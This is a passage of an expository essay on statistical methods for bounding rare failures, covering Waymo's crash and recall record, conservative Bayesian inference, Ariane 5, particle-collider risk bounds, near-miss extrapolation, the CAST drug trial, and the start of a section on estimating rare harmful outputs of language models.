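A library can't include a type of situation that nobody has seen or imagined. The developer can still estimate how often the car will meet one, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Take N observations from the operational profile, sort them into types, and count the types that appeared exactly once. If there are n₁ of them, then

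P(next observation is a new type) ≈ n₁/N

To see why, let type i have probability pᵢ. The expected number of types that appear exactly once in N observations is Σ N · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N gives Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the expected total probability of the types that N − 1 observations would miss. When N is large, this is almost the same as the expected total for N observations.

Suppose a test fleet drives a million miles and records 2,000 events in which the car had to brake hard. Engineers sort the events into 60 types, eight of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type is the share of events whose type appeared only once, which is 8/2,000, or 0.4%. If events continue at the same rate, the engineers should expect about eight events of unfamiliar types in the next million miles.

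If 1% of those unfamiliar events end in a serious crash, they add 0.08 serious crashes per million miles, even if the car passes every test in the library. Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers in its operating areas at about 0.21. When there are many rare types of event, more driving only slowly reduces the chance that the next event is of a new type. If ten times the mileage yields 20,000 events and 30 types that appeared once, that chance falls to 0.15%, less than a threefold reduction.

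The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide the events. If they merge "pedestrian crosses" with "pedestrian crosses pushing a bicycle", a type that appeared once may disappear from the count, although the car may handle the two very differently. The estimate also applies only where the fleet collected its data, so a million miles in Phoenix are little help in estimating how often snow in Denver would produce a new type of event.

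If every type appeared at least twice, the estimated chance of a new type is zero, but a type with a probability of 0.15% would still be absent from 2,000 observations about 5% of the time. The method also doesn't measure how dangerous a new type would be, so the new types could all be harmless, or one of them could kill a pedestrian nearly every time it occurs.

### Fatal crashes replayed in simulation

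Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, used fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 to test the company's driving software. They kept 72 of the 107 crashes, leaving out those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph and those where Waymo had no suitable map. An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why.

The team then replaced one human driver at a time with the simulated Waymo car. Placing the car at the crash site would often have changed the timing so much that the vehicles no longer met, so the team worked out a starting point from which the two paths would cross if neither driver reacted. This point was also far enough back that the car couldn't yet detect the other vehicle. The other driver never took evasive action, which made the test harder.

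| Human driver replaced | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The car earned the perfect score in the first row just by obeying the rules and holding its lane, because the human drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or failed to give way. These simulations test whether the software repeats fatal human mistakes, but they can't show how often it makes mistakes of its own. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that other methods are needed to assess crashes the automated car starts.

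The second row is more informative. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the car needed no urgent manoeuvre. In the four crashes that became less severe, another vehicle turned left in front of the car at the last moment. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in the best of these cases, but only from 48% to 37% in the worst. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

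Scanlon and colleagues generally ran one version of each crash, with typical sensor performance and little or no other traffic. A single simulated run can hide a near miss, as it did in Fremont and colleagues' track test. Repeating the reconstructions with worse sensor performance, slightly different speeds and a lorry blocking the view would have shown how many of the 32 successes were narrow.

### The record on the road

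Waymo's *From the road* (2026), published in June, covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March. The cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (47 fewer) than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June, according to Waymo, the total had reached 271.3 million miles, with 95% fewer such crashes (55 fewer). The later figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

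The difference between 3 and 58 is far too large to be luck. If we treat the 58 as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The mileage therefore supports a strong claim about serious injuries on the streets where the cars drove, provided that the human benchmark is roughly right.

The results for different types of crash allow a rough check of the simulations. Waymo reports these numbers for crashes with any injury:

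| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The pattern fits the reconstructions well. Rear-end crashes were the only type in which the simulated car brought no improvement, and they are also the type in which the real cars have the smallest advantage. The simulated car avoided all 20 crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, while the real cars had about a tenth of the expected number. These results are consistent, because 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, but the simulated result did not mean that the real cars would have no such crashes.

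This is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. The reconstructions covered fatal crashes in one city and used the software of February 2021, which Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) described as the version then on the road. The later record covers mostly less severe crashes in five metropolitan areas, with many newer versions of the software. A simulator could be wrong about individual crashes and still correctly predict that a car without a drunk or speeding driver will do well at intersections.

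The mileage supports a much weaker claim about deaths. At the 2013 national rate in the RAND report, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. If the robotaxis had been involved in none, the 95% upper bound on their death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the human rate. One death would raise the bound to about 1.7. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It points to the Chandler reconstructions as another way to judge the technology's potential, so simulations still substitute for road mileage as evidence about deaths.

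That could change fairly soon if the cars are as good at avoiding deaths as they are at avoiding serious injuries. A fleet with a true death rate 90% below the human rate has a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even with one death, about 435 million miles would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than the national average. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week and would reach that distance in less than another year, although the result would combine data from many versions of the software.

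### The human benchmark

Any comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers, roads and crashes the analyst counts. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's robotaxis travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped. The human benchmark partly accounts for this, because it uses police records from the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where the robotaxis drive most. But it can't adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are usually higher late at night. It also leaves out freeways and covers almost no driving in snow.

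The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk, tired and distracted ones. This makes it the right comparison for estimating how robotaxis change the number of crashes in a city, but it doesn't show that robotaxis drive better than a sober, attentive person. The benchmark also includes older cars, which may favor Waymo, though apparently only slightly. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, which Waymo describes on its data page, the robotaxis had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

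Robotaxis sometimes travel empty, which can lower their injury count regardless of how safely they drive. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Human drivers fail to report some crashes to the police, and Waymo does not correct for this in its benchmark for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. However, Waymo's own latest count of three could still rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case as unknown if the report has not arrived by publication.

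These objections might move the 95% by several points, but they are unlikely to erase a difference of three against 58. A more serious limitation is that the record includes only crashes, so a robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus while children are boarding doesn't add to the total unless it hits something.

### School buses

In the United States, traffic generally has to stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights and extending a stop sign. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

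Waymo described this fault in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Most of its cars received the new release in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. Police issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA estimated that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week at the time, which gives roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles. Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July, but the fault was introduced in August, so those earlier miles provided no evidence about it.

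Better coverage in the sense of Good and Turing would not have helped either, because stopped school buses were a familiar type of situation and Waymo had written a feature for them. The failure came from combining that old feature with a new prediction method. To catch it beforehand, engineers would have had to rerun the school bus tests on the new release with enough variation to make the software mispredict what the bus would do.

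Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated the cars between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The filing does not describe that validation, so an outsider can't tell how many bus encounters Waymo simulated, whether it tested with a real bus, or what failure rate the tests could have ruled out.

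In early December, Waymo said it believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. By 23 January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents since the start of the school year, including some after the December recall (Education Week, 2026).

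The best-documented case, on 12 January, had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop.

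A library that tests only the driving software would count this case as a success, since the car stopped and requested help. But safety also depends on the assistant, the video feed and the time available to answer. If cars request help in a tenth of bus encounters and assistants are wrong 1% of the time, one encounter in a thousand goes wrong however good the software is. Simulation could include recorded mistakes by assistants, but the developer would first have to measure how often assistants make mistakes under real working conditions.

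In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

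The new count shows that the fix did not end the problem, but the failure rate may still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles, while Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If the rate fell by 80% and the cars then drove ten times as far, two-thirds of all incidents would still come after the fix. Comparing the rates requires the number of school bus encounters before and after the fix. Waymo's own figure has a similar weakness, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires somebody to report the car.

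Waymo also pointed out in its filing that no collisions had occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability reduces the danger but does not remove it. On 23 January 2026, in a separate incident that NHTSA is investigating, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school.

### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

On 20 November 2026, Waymo announced two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed with a software update before filing the recall. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision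 or an injury. In one case, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

Waymo had already issued a recall over a similar problem with closed lanes earlier in 2026. It covered thousands of robotaxis that could drive past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. As with the school buses, the robotaxis failed again in a known type of situation after a recall. The Good–Turing estimate counts a type of situation as covered once it has appeared twice, whether or not the developer has fixed the failure.

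The 95% reduction in serious crashes can't show how dangerous these incidents were, because the benchmark covers surface streets and Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a separate comparison. California's regulator judged the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. The company is still working on a permanent fix, which it will have to test against closed lanes before the cars return to freeways.

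## Evidence from earlier versions, similar systems and near misses

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. Anyone who counts them all as evidence about the current version assumes that it is at least as safe as its predecessors. Borrowed evidence always depends on an assumption of this kind. A developer who uses evidence from an earlier version or a similar system assumes that the differences do not make failure more likely. Physicists who point to natural events as proof that an experiment is safe assume that those events posed the same danger, at least as severely. Analysts who predict crashes from near misses assume that both come about in the same way.

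### Conservative Bayesian inference

Hardly anyone can defend a complete Bayesian prior for a failure rate near 10⁻⁸, but an assessor may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the developers met their safety target". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after testing.

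*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works through an example with the figures from the RAND report. An assessor wants to be 95% sure that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013. The developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than that. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that they succeeded, perhaps because the car has a simple safety subsystem that engineers could check thoroughly.

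The least favourable prior places 90% of the probability on the worst rate that still meets the target, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and the other 10% just above the claimed rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A rate just above the claim is the hardest for a clean record to exclude, whereas a short test would rule out a much higher rate.

Before the test, the odds that the claim is true are 9 to 1. After n miles without a death, they are

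9 × e^(n × (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰))

Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the exponential has to reach 19/9, or about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, compared with 275 million in RAND's classical calculation.

The saving comes entirely from the prior. If the assessor is only 10% sure that the developers met their target, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. At 50% it is 273 million, close to RAND's figure, and at 95% the formula requires no road testing. A regulator who accepts 69 million miles should therefore ask where the 90% came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what share of similar systems that passed similar checks proved as safe as intended after long use, but self-driving cars have few predecessors to count.

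With the same prior, no amount of test driving can support a claim that the rate is below the developers' target, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

A death during the test also increases the required mileage far more than in the classical calculation. Under the least favourable prior, a car that met its target would then have the lowest fatality rate the assessor considers possible, here 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so a death is strong evidence that the car misses its target. The formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles, while the classical requirement rises only to 435 million.

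Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model. If an assessor finds the most conservative prior for a bound on the death rate and reuses it to predict the chance of a year without deaths, the prediction can be too optimistic.

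### A new version that is "no worse"

Suppose the car completes its 69 million miles without a death, and the developers then release new software. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor how confident they are that the new version's death rate is no higher than the old one's. They calculate how many more death-free miles the new version needs to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
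|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old, the new version still needs more than a quarter as many test miles as the old one did. At 80% confidence, it needs more than twice as many. That is more than the 69 million miles that starting afresh would take if the assessor were again 90% sure that the new version met the target. Here the assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old.

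Extra miles from the old version reduce the miles required of the new version up to a point, then increase them. If the old record is extremely long and clean, the least favourable explanation is that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not, since the old record can't remove the doubt about the change. At 80% confidence, the miles required of the new version then grow without limit as the old record gets longer.

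The method also applies when the software stays the same and the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which engineers test a car in a city during autumn and winter and then want to use it there in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, and the engineers offer this difference as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse.

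The car has already handled 200 summer scenarios without failing. If it also handles 1,000 winter scenarios without failing, confidence that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000 rises from 84.4% to 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of more winter testing levels off. The 90% remains a judgement. Summer has fewer difficult situations, but a car that copes well with rain could still do badly in strong glare.

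### Ariane 5

The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket trusted a similar system too much when they reused Ariane 4's guidance software almost unchanged. On the first flight, on 4 June 1996, both guidance units shut down about 30 seconds after lift-off, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the shutdown to a routine that aligned the guidance platform before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown interrupted at the last moment. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

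The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and a backup can take over. The backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

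Both rockets carried the same fault, but their operational profiles differed. The software would also have failed on Ariane 4 if the value had become that large. It could never do so on Ariane 4's trajectory, so successful Ariane 4 flights could not have revealed the fault, however many there were. Waymo's school bus failures came instead from a software change, which made the cars mishandle a familiar situation.

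Simulation would have been better evidence than the flight record. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the guidance units, so nobody tested them on that trajectory. In simulations of the complete flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. After the accident, simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the fault.

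### Staged deployment

A developer can also use the system's own early operation as evidence, starting with a few vehicles and adding more while nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much future operation a record without mishaps can support. Their simplest model starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause a mishap. If the system does have such a fault, they assume the least favourable failure rate.

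Suppose the system has run for a time T without a mishap. Let u be the chance that a faulty system would have survived that long. The probability of surviving for a further kT is then

[P + (1 − P) · uᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) · u]

and the method takes the value of u that makes this smallest. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the result is 94%, so one year without a mishap gives at least a 94% chance of five more. An observer with no prior opinion would put that chance at only one in six, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. As in the driving example, the prior accounts for most of the confidence.

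The five years apply to a fleet of constant size. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, the fleet accumulates the same amount of operation sooner, and a year without a mishap supports only about 1.45 more years. In one example, an operator runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period for which the operator can be 95% confident of no mishap drops at once to ten months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the period drops only to 15.4 months.

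Bishop and colleagues consider the model suitable for simple systems in controlled places, such as a self-driving truck in a mine, where engineers could plausibly build a safety monitor with no dangerous faults. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for a short early period. The model assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. A single mishap destroys all the confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault.

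*SCSC Talk* (2022), a talk abstract, objects that this kind of reasoning exposes road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of software updates have the same problem. The model partly supports the objection. A 10% chance of a dangerous fault means up to a 10% chance of an eventual mishap, however slowly the fleet grows. Slow growth limits the number of vehicles on the road when the fault first appears, but members of the public still discover it. The talk proposes basing each expansion on the safety case instead of test mileage. An operator could then stop expanding when one of the safety case's assumptions proved false, even without an accident.

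### Missing details in the record

Old records often leave out details that nobody needed at the time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out its plan or to intervene. A log may record that the monitor failed without recording whether it intervened needlessly or didn't intervene when it should have.

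As long as there are no failures, the assessor needs the same number of decisions for 95% confidence with or without the omission.

After one failure, the assessor can regain 95% confidence with a further failure-free run if the analysis ignores the type of error. If the analysis takes the type into account, the result depends on which other assumptions the assessor can justify. Suppose the assessor can say only that the total error rate must exceed some tiny minimum. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor would never make this kind of error, so a single one proves that the monitor is not good, and no further run, however long, can restore the lost confidence.

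If the assessor can defend a minimum rate for each type of error, the requirement is finite but still very large. For a monitor that fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, the requirement is about 10¹³ more correct decisions, a thousand times as many as in the analysis without error types. An assessor whose records don't separate error types may therefore believe the analysis is cautious when it is far too optimistic. This matters especially for evidence borrowed from an older system, because the new system's assessor had no say in what the old system's operators recorded.

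Interpreting even a detailed log of real driving may require simulation. When the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, Salako and Muhammad note that analysts must use the data from before the intervention to reconstruct whether the car would have crashed otherwise, and that the answer depends on their model.

The same paper also examines an assessor who is not certain that successive decisions are independent. The assessor's confidence at first rises as the record without failures grows, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long failure-free period may mean only that conditions stayed easy.

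### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

Some evidence comes from natural events that have been occurring for billions of years. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened, physicists considered whether it could produce a dangerous strangelet, a hypothetical particle of matter containing strange quarks. If such a particle were stable enough and negatively charged, it could absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. Busza and colleagues, and Dar and colleagues, pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, cause similar collisions all the time.

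RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. If N similar natural collisions have caused no catastrophe, the total risk is at most about 6 × 10¹¹/N by the rule of three. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays and has survived for 4.5 billion years. From this, Busza and colleagues obtained upper bounds between 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁵ for RHIC's ten years, depending on their assumptions. Dar and colleagues argued that strangelets formed in space would end up in stars and make them explode. From the observed number of exploding stars, they obtained a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸.

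Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways the natural collisions might differ from the artificial ones. The Moon's surface contains plenty of iron but very little gold, so bounds from the Moon treat iron as a substitute for gold. If only collisions between two gold-like nuclei count, the Moon provides no useful bound.

The two cases also differ in how fast a strangelet would move. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so any strangelet would fly off fast and might break up before doing harm, whereas RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. The argument from exploding stars avoids that difficulty, but it depends on strangelets surviving in space until they become part of a star. It therefore can't rule out a strangelet that lasts only a day, which could destroy the Earth without harming the stars.

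*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) criticizes the size of the bounds. With six billion people alive at the time, a catastrophe probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and 10⁻⁵ to 60,000. Busza and colleagues had at first described a bound of about 10⁻⁴ as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew such statements and relied on theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets do not exist or could not form. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with radiation safety policy, the risk would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even if future generations were given no value. Kent also stressed that the published figures were upper bounds, so the actual risk could be far lower or zero.

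Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, addressed the problem of speed for a different hypothetical danger, microscopic black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Their work shows how to strengthen this kind of argument, though it does not repair the strangelet bounds. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that, without an electric charge, it could pass straight through the Earth, whereas the collider might make slow ones that stayed. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. They calculated that any black hole able to destroy the Earth within the Sun's lifetime would have destroyed such stars long before they reached their observed ages.

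The choice of stars also greatly increases the exposure. A 2008 safety review for CERN, which runs the LHC, estimated that cosmic-ray collisions on Earth had already been equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. By the rule of three, Earth's record alone would only bound the risk at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per programme, far too weak by Kent's standard.

This analogy is stronger than most because the laws of physics don't change between versions, and the same particles colliding at the same energy have the same possible outcomes everywhere. White dwarfs are a stricter test than the Earth because they would trap black holes that would pass through the Earth. Astronomers would also notice if old white dwarfs were missing, so the argument avoids the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in relying on the Earth's survival. The remaining doubt is about how black holes would slow down and grow.

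### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and traffic engineers can measure how close they were. At an intersection, they often measure the time between one car leaving a spot and another arriving there. A gap of zero means a collision. Engineers can estimate how often collisions happen by extrapolating from small gaps to zero with extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record.

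The analyst sets a threshold, say one second, and keeps only the smaller gaps. Let y be the amount by which a gap falls short of the threshold. For a wide class of distributions, a mathematical theorem says that if the threshold is strict enough, the shortfalls nearly follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(shortfall exceeds y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how large the shortfalls typically are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly shortfalls become rarer as they get larger. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ makes extreme shortfalls more common than they are at ξ = 0, and a negative ξ limits how large they can be.

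The predicted number of crashes is very sensitive to the shape. A hypothetical intersection has 4,800 gaps below one second each year and σ = 0.1 seconds. A crash there is a shortfall of at least one second.

| Shape ξ | Probability that a gap below one second ends in a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 |
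| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 |

A month of filming yields about 400 of these gaps. If the true shape ξ is 0, its 95% margin of error is about ±0.1, wide enough to include every value of ξ in the table. Errors in σ partly cancel errors in ξ, but the prediction is still uncertain by a factor of roughly 50 in each direction. A full year of filming reduces that to a factor of about three. Counting crashes would take nearly 20 years to reach similar precision, so the method can save a lot of time if its assumptions hold.

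In *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) compared such predictions with records of right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. The prediction fell within the confidence interval from the recorded crashes at seven intersections. The predictions were imprecise because the observation periods were short, so the five misses do not prove that the method is wrong. Songchitruksa and Tarko estimated that three to six weeks of observation would be about as precise as four years of crash counts. Because these crashes are common enough to count at a single intersection, the comparison offers little support for extrapolating to failures thousands of times rarer.

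The theorem does not determine how strict the threshold must be, and the observed near misses may not include the main cause of crashes. Most near misses may involve drivers who braked late, while many crashes involve drivers who never braked. Suppose that at the invented intersection, one gap in 20,000 involves a driver who has fallen asleep and always ends in a crash. These gaps would add 0.24 crashes per year, more than doubling the prediction for ξ = 0. But a month of filming would have a 98% chance of recording none of them, and the curve would appear to fit just as well. Researchers who extrapolate across chatbot queries have the same problem.

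### A proxy that improved while more patients died

Extreme value theory at least uses a measure that reaches zero in a crash, but many proxies have only a statistical link to the outcome, and an intervention can break that link. A well-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, expecting them to save lives.

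In the trial, doctors first gave patients the drugs and checked their heartbeats. Only patients whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed entered the main comparison. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

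The treatment had worked, as measured by the proxy, in every patient who entered the comparison. The usual explanation is that the drugs slow the electrical signals in the heart, which suppresses the extra beats but can also start a fatal rhythm in damaged tissue. Irregular beats were linked to death among untreated patients, but that link gave the wrong prediction for treated patients because the drugs affected the risk of death in another way.

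A similar reversal could occur with self-driving cars. Companies have reported how often a human driver takes over from the software, an event called a disengagement, and readers often treat a falling rate as a sign of safety. Zhao and colleagues call this interpretation wrong and potentially dangerous. As the software improves, the driver may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when it matters. The disengagement rate would then fall partly because the driver had become a weaker safeguard. A company that wants a better figure could also tell its drivers to take over less often.

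### Tests for an analogy

A developer should use evidence from another system in a safety case only if three conditions hold. The same mechanism must cause the failure in both systems, the other system's exposure must have been comparable or harsher, and people must have been able to see any failure that occurred. If the mechanism is the same, a short formula shows how much the other two conditions matter.

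Suppose the old system completed n independent trials with no recorded failure. Let s be the smallest chance that operators would have noticed and recorded a failure of any type. Let r be the largest factor by which any situation is more common in the new use than in the old. At 95% confidence, the new failure probability is at most about

3r / (s · n)

For example, suppose a delivery robot completes 300,000 trips in one hospital with no recorded collision, which by itself gives a bound of 10⁻⁵ per trip. In a second hospital, wet floors are four times as common, and no other situation is more than four times as common. If staff at the first hospital would have reported at least half of any collisions, the bound for the second is 8 × 10⁻⁵ per trip.

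If a situation never occurred in the old use, r is infinite and there is no bound, as happened with Ariane 5's new trajectory. There is also no bound if operators could never have noticed a type of failure, because s is then zero. A developer can estimate r from records of the two environments, and s by staging failures and counting how many the operators report. Neither measurement shows whether the mechanism is the same. The doctors who prescribed the heart drugs could measure irregular beats precisely, but they needed a trial that counted deaths to find out that the drugs were killing patients.

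## Experiments: measuring rare outputs of language models

Testers of language models have two advantages over testers of cars and reactors. First, if they have full access to the model, they can calculate the exact probability of any answer, which importance sampling requires. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one, so testers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to get the probability of the whole answer. Second, the tests run on the actual model, so the results don't depend on the accuracy of a simulation.

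A failure can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because the model rarely gives a bad answer to a prompt that people often send. Suppose chatbots A and B each fail once in a million conversations. A always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million and never to any other. B has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to each prompt. Anyone who finds A's prompt can get the harmful answer whenever they like. No prompt reliably gets one from B, but a person who sends it the same prompt a million times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

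Zhao's formula for the failure probability assumed a program that always responds to a situation in the same way. For a chatbot that draws its answers at random, the 0 or 1 in that formula becomes a probability e(x):

failure probability = Σ P(x) · e(x)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls e(x) the elicitation probability of the query x and studies how the largest elicitation probabilities grow as a model receives more queries. A slightly earlier paper made the answers deterministic and looked only for rare prompts.

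### Rare prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used tiny models with one, two or four layers that always chose the most likely next token. Each prompt was a random string of tokens from one of eight distributions, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words, and the rare event was the model outputting a particular target token. To obtain reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion prompts through each model, then chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs. The reference probabilities are themselves rough at the bottom of the range, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

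Two of the methods used importance sampling, with proposals that favoured prompts likely to produce the target output. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while producing an answer. The better of these two split each set of activations into two parts and recombined parts from different prompts, turning 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, much as engineers once assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

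Importance sampling gave the best estimates, recombination came next, and the simplest extrapolation did barely better than guessing the same number for every target. But importance sampling has to find a prompt that triggers the event, and it often estimated zero because it found none. Wu and Hilton give an extreme example, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, yet the code's probability is easy to calculate because the codes are effectively random. They hope that methods based on activations will eventually work where searching does not.

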